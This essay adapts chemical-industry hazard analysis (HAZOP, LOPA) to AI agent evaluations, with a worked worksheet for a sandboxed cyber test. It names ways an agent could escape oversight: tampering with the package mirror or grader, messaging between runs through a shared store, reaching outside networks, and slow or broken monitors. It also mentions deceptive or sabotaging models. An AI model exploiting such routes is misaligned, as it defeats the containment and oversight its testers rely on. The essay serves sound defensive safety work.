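# Process hazard analysis for risky AI experiments

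## What process hazard analysis is, and which AI experiments are risky

Process hazard analysis (PHA) is a structured review in which a team works out how an industrial process could cause harm and what safeguards exist against it, ideally before the process starts. Chemical companies developed it for plants that hold large amounts of flammable or toxic material. In one method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team goes through a design part by part and applies standard prompts, such as "no", "more" or "reverse", to what each part is supposed to do. In another, layers of protection analysis (LOPA), the team takes one possible accident at a time and estimates how often it would happen, given the safeguards against it.

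AI laboratories and government institutes have a related problem with experiments that give a capable AI model tools and a difficult task inside an isolated computer system. They rely on the isolation to contain the model's actions, but incidents in 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute gave them reason to doubt that it always will.

### From a phenol plant to federal law

HAZOP began at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). In the early 1960s, ICI managers used a technique called critical examination to question management decisions, and a production manager named Ken Gee applied it to the design of a new phenol plant. According to C&I's *Safety first* (2016), three people met three days a week for four months to look for ways the process might depart from its design and what would follow if it did. Flavell-While writes in the profile *Trevor Kletz*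 that the exercise revealed many hazards and operating problems that nobody would otherwise have foreseen. Kletz, an ICI safety adviser, promoted HAZOP and often gets credit for it, but he did not invent it.

Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates the phenol study to 1964 and the first trial of the full method, on a boiler plant, to 1968. Around that time ICI had abandoned a new vinyl acetate plant within six months of starting it, and fires had killed people at its sites in three successive years. The name "hazard and operability" covers both dangers like the fires and operating problems like those at the abandoned plant.

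An accident at another company, Nypro, spread such methods beyond ICI. Nypro's plant at Flixborough, in England, made an ingredient of nylon by passing hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through six linked reactors. In March 1974 staff found a crack in the fifth reactor. They removed it and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe supported by scaffolding, so that production could continue. According to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, by the UK regulator HSE, nobody drew the modification or pressure-tested it. On 1 June the pipe gave way, and the cloud of vapour exploded and killed 28 workers. HSE leaves open the possibility that a fire on a smaller pipe came first. According to *Flixborough*, by the safety consultant Robin Turney, the official inquiry thought that highly improbable and blamed a modification that had destroyed the integrity of a well-designed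 plant.

Even a perfect review of the original design could not have covered a pipe that staff added later. The remedy is management of change, the rule that someone must review a change to equipment, materials or procedure before use. Turney thinks that such a system, together with the sound design principles the inquiry recommended, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. He adds that it might have missed the earlier departure of the site's works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, because a resignation does not necessarily trigger a review. The people who later approved the pipe saw a routine plumbing job.

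The Institution of Chemical Engineers offered the first HAZOP courses outside ICI later in 1974, and the first one filled up. Britain also passed the Health and Safety at Work Act and set up a committee on major hazards, whose work led to today's rules for dangerous sites. The United States followed in February 1992, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, issued its final rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*.

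That OSHA rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, is now section 1910.119 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies to processes that hold more than set quantities of listed chemicals, or 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions. The employer must carry out a PHA on each such process. The list of accepted methods includes HAZOP, checklists, "what-if" reviews and two techniques for tracing how equipment failures combine or spread, but not LOPA. The team must have expertise in engineering and operations, at least one employee who knows the process, and someone who knows the review method. It must consider earlier incidents that could have turned catastrophic, human factors, and what happens when the controls fail.

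An international standard, IEC 61882, describes how to run a HAZOP. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 2001. The current edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), applies the method well outside chemistry, with worked examples that include an automatic train protection system, an emergency plan and a procedure for sounding horns in a train yard. IEC notes that a HAZOP requires more information about a system than a checklist does, and that it supplements sound design based on experience and codes of practice but does not replace them.

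### Scenarios first, then safeguards

LOPA assesses accident scenarios but does not identify them, so another study has to come first. P2SAC, the process safety centre at Purdue University, defines LOPA as an analysis of one scenario at a time, meaning one cause paired with one consequence, and adds that the scenarios typically come from a study such as a HAZOP. If the HAZOP team misses a possible accident, LOPA will not assess it. LOPA is the newer of the two methods, and *Independent Protection Layers, a New CCPS Guideline Book* (2009) describes it as semiquantitative. The same paper reports that LOPA's use grew greatly after the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, published its first guidebook on the subject.

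If the cooling fails in a reactor where a batch of chemicals gives off heat, the batch gets hotter, the reaction speeds up, the pressure rises and the vessel may eventually burst. The cooling failure is the initiating event, which starts the accident sequence. A safeguard is any device, system or action that interrupts this sequence or reduces its consequences, such as an operator noticing the rising temperature and shutting off the feed.

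An independent protection layer has to meet a stricter test. *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), defines it as a layer that can stop the scenario without being affected by the initiating event or by any other layer. A relief valve that opens on pressure alone can qualify if it is large enough for the reaction at its worst, because it doesn't depend on the cooling system or the operator. If the cooling failed because a temperature sensor stuck, a high-temperature alarm wired to the same sensor would not protect against that accident. Independence is the first of seven attributes that AIChE says a layer needs. Another is access security, which means that people without authority must not be able to alter or disable the layer.

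Safeguards that look separate can share a weakness, so that one fault disables several of them at once. This is called a common-cause failure, and it happened in 2017 at the Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas. The plant stored organic peroxides, which decompose and burn unless they stay cold. *Extreme Weather, Extreme Consequences*, by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), lists the safeguards that Arkema's own process hazard analysis (PHA) had identified: redundant refrigeration, emergency generators, liquid nitrogen for backup cooling, and refrigerated trailers. Floodwater from Hurricane Harvey disabled all four. More than 350,000 pounds of peroxide burned, some of it in a controlled burn at the end, and 21 people sought medical attention. The PHA team had not documented any flood risk, although the company's insurer had identified one the year before. Employees who had worked at the site for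 decades expected light flooding because that was what they remembered.

Findings are useful only if someone acts on them. OSHA requires the employer to resolve the team's recommendations promptly, on a written schedule. At a new facility, the employer must resolve them before dangerous material enters the process. After that, the employer must review changes before making them and have a team update the whole analysis at least every five years. However, Crawley, writing after half a century of HAZOP, sees some evidence that companies treat the study as a necessary evil and then overlook the actions it calls for.

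### The parts of an agent evaluation

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can or will do. In the simplest kind, the model answers questions, someone marks the answers, and the test affects nothing else. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser, and testing one requires more software around the model. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes this software as a set of tools, a prompting procedure, and error handling that helps the model recover when a step goes wrong.

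The institute uses many "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent must find a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a target computer system. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Typically, the model receives the task and writes a command, which executes in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment set up by the testers. Network rules determine which other machines the sandbox can reach, such as only the target, the target and a server that supplies software, or the whole internet. The model receives the result and writes its next command, repeating this until it submits a flag or runs out of time. A grader, usually a program, checks the flag. A monitor, which may be a person, a set of automatic rules or another AI model, watches the actions as they happen or reads the logs afterwards. In some set-ups, the monitor can stop the run.

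The grader and the monitor check different things. If the grader checks only whether the agent obtained the flag, an agent that got it by a route the testers did not intend still receives full marks, so a good score is not evidence that the agent stayed within the limits of the test.

An agent can leave those bounds in two ways. In an escape, it gets past the isolation of its sandbox. "Unsanctioned action" is a broader term for any action outside the scope that the operators intended, whether or not the agent had to escape to take it. For example, if testers connect a sandbox to the open internet and the agent logs in to a stranger's server, the action is unsanctioned even though every barrier may have worked as configured.

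### Why testers switch safeguards off

"Safeguard" has a narrower meaning in AI than in a chemical plant. It usually refers to measures built into or around the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering certain outputs. Testers often want to remove or bypass these measures, because a model's refusal to attack a network reveals little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. UK AISI therefore breaks safeguards, as well as giving models additional training and extra tools such as internet access, to get them to perform near the limit of their abilities. If testers don't get close to that limit, the developer may release the model believing it is less capable than it is.

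In November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers higher-risk tests. In these tests, agents have credentials, network access or the means to execute code, or testers have reduced or disabled the model's safeguards to see the full extent of its cyber abilities. The guidance warns against relying on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards alone. In a plant engineer's terms, the tester deliberately removes one safeguard and often adds access, so the sandbox, network rules and monitor have to control the remaining risk. The agent can also issue commands, some of which may reach the controls themselves, so access security matters more than it would if the hazard were a tank of solvent.

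Chemists have been in a similar position. In the early 1970s ICI set up a group in Manchester to study runaway reactions. Its staff had to measure these reactions while they were out of control, because they could not have learned the same thing from a controlled reaction. They often used equipment they had built themselves, and C&I remarks that the safety testing could itself be hazardous.

Three types of AI experiment carry this kind of risk. The most obvious is the cyber capability test, in which the agent practises actions that would be an attack if aimed at a different target. The second is the autonomy test, which measures whether a system can carry out long sequences of actions in ways that might limit human oversight. These tests need long runs and broad permissions, since a model that must wait for approval at every step cannot show much autonomy. The third is the experiment on a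 model with deliberately harmful tendencies. For instance, researchers may train a model to deceive its users or sabotage its work to find out whether their detection methods would catch it. The hazard comes from the model's tendencies, which an otherwise harmless task can bring out.

An agent with tools can do damage during a test. Question-and-answer tests of dangerous chemistry or biology can produce information that nobody should publish, but that information would do harm only if a person used it.

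### Can a review find the routes, and can it settle whether to run?

The first question is whether a team could use these methods to find, before the first run, how an agent might act outside its test environment. One reason for doubt is that an agent, unlike a chemical such as cyclohexane, tries one approach after another to finish its task, and it may be better at breaking into computers than the team is. But a HAZOP does not depend on predicting anybody's reasoning. The team starts with the purpose of each part of the system and works out how that part could fail to serve it. For example, a network rule that lets too much through is a fault regardless of who discovers it, an engineer or an agent.

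It is harder to say whether a review can also help decide if an experiment should go ahead, because plant reviews mostly start after that decision. OSHA requires employers to identify, evaluate and control hazards, but not to show that the product is worth making. LOPA compares a risk with a tolerance the company has already set, and does not count benefits. An experiment yields knowledge, some of which may prevent worse harm later, so a decision about whether to run it has to weigh that benefit too.

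In process safety, inherently safer design means removing or shrinking a hazard instead of adding safeguards against it. Kletz argued that the Flixborough explosion was so large because the plant held several hundred tonnes of flammable material. It held that much partly because only 6% of what entered the reactors was used on each pass and the rest was recirculated. A better process would have needed less. Researchers can apply the same idea to an AI experiment by asking how much access, and how capable a model, their question requires.

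## How a HAZOP works, applied to an agent's test environment

A HAZOP starts with a team and a drawing. The IEC recommends at least four people and rarely more than seven, because larger teams work more slowly. The *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) from the Department of Planning in New South Wales, Australia, written for the state's hazardous plants, suggest five to eight. The leader knows the method well and comes from outside the project, so they aren't defending their own design. A recorder takes the minutes, a designer explains how each part should work, and someone who will run the plant explains what people will actually do with it. At least one member needs the authority to approve changes, including costly ones.

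For a chemical plant, the drawing is a piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the pipes, vessels, valves and instruments. The leader divides it into nodes, which the team examines one at a time. (IEC's first edition calls them "parts", according to Primatech's *Comparison of HAZOP Application Guide*.) According to the US Department of Energy (2004), the team may miss deviations if a node covers too much of the process. If it covers too little, the study becomes tedious, and a cause can end up in a different node from its consequence. Inexperienced leaders tend to choose too many nodes, which is safer than choosing too few.

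For each node, the designer states the design intention, which is what the node should do and within what limits. The team then combines a guide word with a parameter, such as flow or temperature, to describe a deviation from that intention. For example, "no" and "flow" give "no flow". The IEC's basic list has seven guide words, and four more cover timing and order.

| Guide word | General meaning | On a cooling-water line |
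|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intention happens | No water flows |
| More | A quantity is too large | The water is too warm |
| Less | A quantity is too small | The flow drops |
| As well as | Something extra happens | The water carries rust into the line |
| Part of | Only some of the intention happens | Water reaches one of two cooling coils |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | Water runs back towards the pump |
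| Other than | Something else happens instead | Another liquid fills the line |
| Early, late | The clock time is wrong | Cooling starts after the reactor has heated up |
| Before, after | The order is wrong | The operator adds a chemical before opening the water valve |

The team skips combinations that are meaningless. For each of the others, it looks for causes, works out the consequences, notes the existing safeguards and decides whether to recommend an action. The recorder enters all this in one row of a worksheet, with the name of whoever is responsible for any action. The meeting is meant to find problems, so the New South Wales guidance tells teams to put off any solution that isn't obvious and carry on.

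### One pipe, two deviations

The batch reactor described earlier relies on cooling water, which a pipe brings to the jacket around it. The pipe's design intention might be to supply 200 litres a minute, at no more than 20°C, for as long as the reaction lasts.

The team begins with "no flow". The pump could stop, the control valve could stick shut, a filter could clog, or a maintenance worker could leave a hand valve closed. In each case the reaction may run away and burst the vessel. At T2 Laboratories in December 2007, for example, an operator could not start the cooling water, and the temperature and pressure kept rising (University of Michigan, 2021).

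The team records the relief valve as a safeguard but still writes "vessel bursts" as the consequence. The Department of Energy tells teams to describe consequences as if the active protection had failed, because otherwise a serious hazard with a good safeguard looks like a minor one. The team then asks whether the safeguards are enough. Here it might recommend a low-flow alarm that also shuts off the chemical feed, and assign the instrument engineer to look into it.

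"Reverse flow" takes more thought, since the pump pushes water towards the reactor. The arrow on the drawing shows this intended direction, but the pipe can carry liquid either way. Suppose the pump stops and the wall between reactor and jacket has a small leak. If the pressure is higher in the reactor than in the water line, chemicals enter the jacket and travel back into a cooling system that may serve other parts of the site. The usual remedy is a non-return valve, which closes when the flow reverses. IEC's worked example includes a similar case, where reactor pressure pushes material back into a supply tank.

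A team may also find a plausible cause without knowing what would follow. A Department of Energy worksheet for a supply line of hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive and toxic chemical, lists a closed valve as a cause with "consequences unknown" in the next unit. The listed action is to determine those consequences.

### From pipes to data

IEC's definition of material already includes data and software, and the New South Wales guidance describes a separate computer HAZOP for plant control systems. For such systems, "no" in IEC's first edition means that no data or control signal passes, "more" means that data moves faster than intended, and "as well as" means that extra or false signals appear. The edition lists "reverse" as usually not relevant.

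That may be reasonable for a sensor that sends readings to a controller, but a team that copied the list for an agent's test environment would drop one of the guide words it needs most. Any service that answers requests has to accept data from the agent first, so the connection carries data in both directions, and the agent may be able to change something it should only read.

Researchers have adapted HAZOP to related systems. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) combines it with UML, a standard way of drawing software, to study robots that work near people. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) deals with systems that contain machine learning. Its nodes are the functions the system performs, and the analysis also covers the data and commands that pass between them. The parameters depend on expert knowledge of each node.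 *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) suggests HAZOP in a catalogue of risk-management strategies for systems built on language models, but does not work through a study.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a server program. Testers have switched off the model's refusals. Each agent works in a container, an isolated environment on a shared machine, and attacks a target server the laboratory owns. The agent can install tools from a package mirror, a local copy of public software libraries. The HAZOP divides this setup into six nodes.

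| Node | Design intention |
|---|---|
| Agent container | Execute one agent's commands without affecting anything outside |
| Package mirror | Supply approved software that the agent can read but not change |
| Outbound network | Carry traffic to the target and the mirror, and nowhere else |
| Credentials | Let the agent log in to the target during one run |
| Task and grader | Set a solvable task, store the agent's results and score them without revealing the answer |
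| Monitor | Show every action to a person or program that can stop the run in time |

The parameters need translating too. Data flow replaces liquid flow. Access rights, meaning what an account may read, change or execute, have no close equivalent in a pipe. Time covers the length of a run, how long a password stays valid, and the delay before a monitor reacts. The team also considers compute (the processing power an agent can use), the number of agents, and the difficulty of the task.

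Six nodes, six parameters and the seven basic guide words give 252 combinations. Many, such as "reverse compute", make no sense. The worksheet below lists ten of the meaningful combinations.

| Node and deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container: more agents | The launch program restarts failed runs without limit | Agents try every barrier many more times, and the monitor falls behind | Time limit on each run | Cap the total; review any increase beforehand |
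| Mirror: reverse flow of data | The mirror accepts uploads as well as downloads | An agent alters software that other machines later install | Password for uploads | Remove the upload function; confirm that a test upload fails |
| Mirror: internet traffic as well as local copies | The mirror fetches missing packages on request | The agent has an indirect connection to the internet | Network rules, but only on the container | Fill the mirror in advance, then disconnect it |
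| Network: more destinations | A rule permits a whole range of addresses | The agent reaches other people's machines | A block on all unlisted addresses | List each permitted machine; test the rules from inside the container |
| Credentials: more access rights | A tester reuses a staff account | The agent can change the laboratory's own systems | Password expires after 90 days | Create a limited account for each run; cancel it afterwards |
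| Task: no solution | Someone has repaired the flaw in the target | The agent spends its time on whatever else it can reach | Time limit on each run | Solve each task before the run; let the agent report an impossible task |
| Grader: more access rights | The grader and the agent share a container | The agent reads the answer or changes its score | File permissions | Grade on a separate machine |
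| Results store: other than storage | All runs can read and write to one store | Agents exchange messages between runs | Log of file changes | Give each run its own store |
| Monitor: no flow of data | The disk that holds the logs is full | The run continues with nobody watching | Daily check of the logs | Stop the run automatically when logging stops |
| Monitor: late | The monitor reads the logs once an hour | An action is over before anyone can stop it | Manual shutdown | Rehearse a shutdown and time it; hold risky actions for approval |

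Several of the actions match the Australian Signals Directorate's advice in *Securing AI testing environments*, which recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and tests of the emergency shutdown. It also recommends threat modelling, a review of how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. A HAZOP is one way to do this review systematically.

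Anyone who writes a worksheet like this after the incidents of 2026 has a good idea of what to look for. The worksheet therefore illustrates the method, but it is not evidence that a team would have thought of the same deviations before the incidents.

### Four rows in more detail

The tester who drew the diagram probably put an arrow from the mirror to the container, because the agent downloads software. The engineer who looks after the mirror may know that other teams upload their own packages to it. Neither has made a mistake, but neither has any particular reason to raise the subject. The "reverse" row on the worksheet covers "reverse flow of data", so they have to discuss whether anything can travel from the container to the mirror. If it can, the upload password is the only barrier, and the team has to find out who holds it and where they keep it.

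The deviation in the "other than" row is harder to find with an ordinary permissions check. Each agent needs write access to the store to save its results. If agents can also read the store, one can leave a note for another using only operations that the access rules permit. The team can notice that the store is being used for a different purpose only if the design intention states a purpose, such as "store one run's results for the grader", and not just a technical function, such as "accept files".

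"More agents" matters because a rare event becomes likely with enough attempts. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way past a barrier in a single run. If runs are independent, the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The chance could be higher if agents share what they learn, as in the "other than" row. In a HAZOP, increasing a study from ten runs to 1,000 is a deviation that needs its own row, even though a tester may think of it as a larger sample of the same experiment.

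The "no solution" row began as an operability problem. If the flaw in the target no longer exists, every agent fails, and the testers may conclude that the model lacks the skill. But the agent also has no legitimate way to finish, while it still has hours of computing time and instructions to succeed. It will try other approaches, and some of them may involve the grader, the mirror or the network. An agent may also go out of bounds on a solvable task, but an unsolvable one adds this hazard. "No reaction" is a similar hazard in a chemical process, because the unreacted chemicals build up in the vessel and may later react all at once.

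### What the method depends on

The diagram has to be accurate because, as IEC warns, a HAZOP considers only what appears in the design description. A laboratory's diagram may show the connections that engineers set up on purpose and omit those that came with a product by default, like the mirror's upload function. For an existing plant, the New South Wales guidance recommends that the team inspect the site before the study. The equivalent for a test environment is to log in to an empty container, record what it can reach, and correct the diagram. The team should do this on the configuration that the run will use, since a test of last month's network rules is weak evidence about today's.

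A HAZOP should cover more than normal operation. The New South Wales guidance includes start-up and shutdown, and the Process Improvement Institute's *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (2026) discusses regulators' growing pressure on companies to analyse hazards in all modes of operation. For an evaluation, these modes include building the containers, restarting after a crash, and cleaning up. Temporary changes also count as changes to the system, such as when a tester opens the network for ten minutes to install a missing tool.

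The team also needs detailed knowledge of each service. According to the same institute, a complete study needs the most experienced people available and accurate documents. The researchers who design an evaluation may know the model and the task very well but know the mirror, the cloud accounts or the logging system only as users. Without the engineer who maintains the mirror, the team in the example would probably write "no credible cause" in the "reverse" row and move on. IEC allows specialists to attend only the parts that need them, so a laboratory would not have to bring its entire infrastructure staff to every session.

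A team needs to be most careful when it dismisses a deviation. In the New South Wales procedure, the team chooses a deviation and first asks whether it is possible. If the answer is no, the team does not discuss its consequences or safeguards. Teams also discard causes that they consider too unlikely. Plant staff can base that judgement on years of experience with pumps and valves, but nobody has such experience with a model that is about to have its first test. "It would never think of that" is a prediction about the model's abilities, which are often what the evaluation is meant to measure. The leader should insist on a reason that does not depend on such a prediction, such as "The container has no network route to that machine, and we tested it this morning."

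The leader also has to keep people's attention. The New South Wales guidance notes that the work becomes tedious and recommends half-day sessions. If members cannot agree, IEC calls for the reasons to be recorded in the report. This is useful when a junior engineer has a worry that a senior researcher finds far-fetched.

Teams can record everything or only the problems that need action. The shorter record is easier to manage. According to the New South Wales guidance, it is adequate in most cases if it includes the safeguards. Otherwise somebody may later remove a safeguard without knowing why it was there. IEC calls the shorter record a minimum and considers it less useful for an audit. For a new kind of experiment, the full record seems worth the extra work, because after an incident it shows whether the team overlooked the route that led to it or considered and rejected that route. The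 full record also lists weaknesses in the test environment, so the laboratory should store it where the agent cannot read it.

IEC says that even with all this in place, no study can guarantee to find every hazard, and the industrial record gives some idea of how much teams miss. *HAZOP–UML* adds that a study can produce doubtful results if its boundary is vague or too wide, or if it has too many or too few guide words. It also says that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, so the adaptation depends on the expertise of whoever does it. The six parameters above are an example, since a different author might have included memory that persists between runs.

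### Two failures at once

Plant teams usually set aside "double jeopardy" scenarios, which require two unrelated failures to begin at about the same time. This saves a great deal of work, and it is reasonable for machinery because independent failures rarely overlap. If a pump and a valve each fail once in ten years, independently, and staff repair each within a day, the two faults will overlap about 0.1 × 0.1 × 2/365 times a year, or once in roughly 18,000 years.

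The convention has limits even in a plant. It does not apply to the failure of a safeguard, because the team already assumes the safeguard may not work when it describes the consequence. It also does not apply to common-cause failures, such as the New South Wales guidance's example of one failed input/output card that disables several control and information channels. And an unnoticed fault can last for months, which leaves plenty of time for a second fault to occur.

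Most of the relevant faults in an agent's test environment, such as a network rule that permits too much, persist until somebody discovers them. If one in ten environments has such a rule, one in ten has an account with excessive rights, and the two faults are independent, then one in a hundred has both for the whole length of every run. If the same engineer set up both in a hurry, the proportion will be higher.

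An agent that gains extra rights through one weakness can also use them to look for the next, whereas a failed pump does not cause anyone to look for a failed valve. The chance of the agent's second failure therefore depends on the first. For these reasons, a team that applies the plant convention to an agent would exclude some of the scenarios it most needs to consider.

IEC's remedy is to finish studying single deviations and then analyse combinations with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. The diagram joins failures with "and" where several must occur together and with "or" where one is enough. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) combines HAZOP and fault trees in this way for systems with machine-learning components.

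A simpler option is to finish the ordinary study, then assume that the agent already controls each node in turn and work out what it could do to each of the others. Six nodes give 30 ordered pairs, which would take five hours at ten minutes each. This extra pass will not find every chain of three or four weaknesses, but the team can follow up the worst pairs. It should also reveal shared dependencies, such as one administrator account that controls both the network rules and the monitor.

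### How long it takes

The Department of Energy's estimates of how long a HAZOP takes come from a 1992 guidebook by the Center for Chemical Process Safety. For a small or simple system, the leader and recorder need 8 to 12 hours to prepare, the team meets for one to three days, and the write-up takes two to six days. For a large or complex process, preparation takes two to four days, the meetings take one to four weeks, and the write-up takes two to six weeks.

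These figures come to about 100 to 260 person-hours for the small study and about 430 to 1,500 for the large one, assuming a six-person team, eight-hour days, and a leader and a recorder who both work full time on the preparation and write-up. With half-day sessions, the small study would take roughly one to three calendar weeks.

The six-node example probably belongs in the small category. If a third of its 252 combinations make sense and the team spends ten minutes on each, the meetings take 14 hours, which is within the published range of one to three days. The extra pass for pairs brings the total to 19 hours. A laboratory's first study would probably take longer, since the plant figures are for experienced leaders and familiar equipment. If the evaluation shares accounts, storage and networks with the rest of the company, the study's boundary grows and the larger estimate becomes more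 realistic. This is another reason to give risky evaluations a small, separate environment.

Whether 260 hours is a lot depends on how often the laboratory has to repeat the study. Researchers change prompts, tools and models constantly, and they would not tolerate a full study each time. Hydro Tasmania (2026), an Australian electricity company, handles a similar problem with two levels of study. High-energy or hazardous systems, such as those with process fluids above a set pressure, require a full study with a trained leader. For minor design changes, the project team can do its own study using guide words and prompts. The team member who leads it needs no formal training but must still follow the procedure.

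An AI laboratory could reserve the full study for a new environment, a new connection to outside systems, or the removal of a model's safeguards. A changed prompt or an extra task could go to the lighter review. A new model is harder to classify because it leaves the drawing unchanged, but a more capable model can bring about causes that the team had dismissed as too difficult. At a minimum, the team should reopen every row it closed for that reason, which is another use for the full record.

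### Language models as assistants

Much of a HAZOP consists of going through combinations and asking what could go wrong, and a language model can produce answers very quickly. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) proposed limiting the model to suggesting lines of inquiry, with a human analyst deciding what to do with them. The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT to support an STPA of several water heater designs. STPA is a different method, which looks for unsafe control decisions and faulty feedback, but the division of labour would be the same in a HAZOP.

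*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how fast the paperwork grows: a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios that lead to harm. In the paper's framework, engineers define the losses and hazards and draw the system. OpenAI's GPT-4o then drafts up to 50 entries at a time from the drawing and definitions, and an engineer deletes the wrong ones and adds any that are missing. The paper reports a high degree of accuracy, whereas it describes two earlier attempts by other researchers as correct about half the time or less. It attributes part of the difference to context, since one earlier approach had given the model a single control action without the rest of the system.

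These models are all several generations old, and a current one would very likely do better, but a better model would not fix the problem with the measure. Raeisdanaei and colleagues counted how many of the drafted entries an engineer accepted as valid. A laboratory can use that count to estimate how much time its staff will waste on bad suggestions, but not how many hazards are missing from both the draft and the engineer's own list. Those missing hazards are the ones that matter for an escape.

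In 2001, IEC accepted software that helps the recorder but objected to packages that replace the leader with a checklist of ready-made deviations. It said such packages could find many hazards and produce a convincing worksheet without the rigour of a real study. This objection applies only partly to language models. Unlike a checklist, a language model can respond to the particular drawing, but a team that receives 300 fluent entries may spend its time approving them and stop looking for others. The team can reduce that risk by working through a node first and asking the model for additions afterwards.

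Raeisdanaei and colleagues also doubt that language models can reason reliably about how severe a hazard is, and they leave that judgement to people. In an agent evaluation, if the assistant is the same model as the one being tested, or a close relative, it may also have the same blind spots, and a model with a tendency to deceive could leave out a route on purpose. A model from another developer would be a better choice, and it should have no access to the test environment.

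## What HAZOP has found and missed in chemical plants

HAZOP went from a tentative idea in the early 1970s to an almost universally accepted method, according to Taylor (2017) in *Automated HAZOP revisited*. It was accepted before researchers had measured how well it worked. Critics often called safety analyses incomplete and inaccurate, but Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, pointed out that their criticism also lacked a sound basis, because researchers had done little to evaluate the methods.

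Suokas proposed three measures. Reliability is how closely the findings of two teams studying the same plant agree. Coverage compares a team's findings with what other methods find, and validity compares them with actual accidents. In a 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas had already applied such tests to HAZOP and to work safety analysis, another method of finding hazards. Both methods produced a lot of information that could help prevent accidents, but both left obvious gaps.

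Suokas concluded that one of the main reasons for the gaps was that the search was closer to a rule of thumb than to an algorithm. The fixed list of guide words makes sure that a team asks about "no flow", but the team has to supply the causes from memory or imagination. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, still count the quality of human imagination among the method's significant challenges.

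### Half the scenarios, or 95% of them

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a databank. They then judged which of the contributing factors each method would have identified in a plant-wide analysis. The four methods were HAZOP and one method each for operators' errors, component failures and management.

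The overall score was 0.55, so the methods would have caught a little over half of the factors. The score was 0.66 for physical equipment, 0.49 for human actions, and 0.33 for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreading of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover management problems mostly in general terms, without identifying the specific weakness behind an incident.

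The 0.55 does not measure HAZOP alone. It is also a judgement of what analysts would have found, made by people who already knew how each accident happened. Hindsight probably made some factors look easier to foresee than they were.

More recent work gives a similar figure. *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) reports that studies done after an incident, to check whether the hazard analysis had predicted it, commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios.

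The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports a much better result from a different kind of test. At several sites, it had two equally expert teams study the same unit separately. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other had found. The institute sells HAZOPs and doesn't give the number of sites or scenarios, so these results call for some caution, but they could be accurate without contradicting the others.

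The paired test measures reliability, but it can't show how many hazards both teams miss. If the teams' omissions were independent, each team would find about 95% of all major scenarios, and both would miss only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). The omissions are unlikely to be independent, because both teams use the same method and probably the same drawings. If a pipe is missing from those drawings, or nobody at the site knows about a chemical reaction, both teams are likely to miss the resulting hazards.

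Judging a HAZOP by the accidents that happen afterwards has the opposite bias. Suppose a plant has 100 possible accident scenarios, all equally likely. A HAZOP team finds 90 of them, and the company cuts the likelihood of each by a factor of ten. Those 90 scenarios now cause as many accidents as nine did before, while the ten that the team missed cause as many as ever. An investigator who examined the plant's accidents over many years would find that the team had predicted nine out of every 19, or 47%, even though it had found 90% of the scenarios.

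This correction matters most for the studies that Park and colleagues describe. It matters less for Suokas and Pyy, who judged what the methods could have found and did not check the findings of earlier reviews. But the lower figure is also relevant to anyone deciding whether to start a process. In the example, the review and the improvements cut the total risk by 81%, and just over half of the remaining risk comes from scenarios that nobody wrote down.

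Another approach is to inspect the study itself. Suokas and Rouhiainen (1989), in *Quality control in safety and risk analyses*, proposed a checklist for judging quality during each phase of an analysis. Rouhiainen, in *Importance of the quality management of safety analysis*, assessed four completed analyses against operating experience and found problems typical of how people carry them out. According to *Ensuring HAZOP Quality*, a conference paper for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, surprisingly little effort has gone into criteria for telling good HAZOPs from bad ones. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, holds the leader mainly responsible for the quality of a review, but adds that the organisation around the leader can also spoil it.

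### What teams tend to miss

Paul Baybutt's *A critique of the Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) study* (2015) examines how the method works but does not measure its results. A summary published by the consultancy Primatech lists weaknesses including the limits of guide words, poor guidance on identifying causes, difficulty focusing on a particular type of hazard, and trouble with reactive chemicals and process changes. Suokas had found a similar problem with identifying causes thirty years earlier.

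Baybutt also criticises the focus on deviations because it can easily lead a team to overlook an intention that is itself dangerous. If the designers meant a vent to release flammable material into the open air, the release is not a deviation. Baybutt is also concerned about how deviations propagate. A team that works node by node has to follow each deviation into the next node and ask what it does there, and the team may stop partway.

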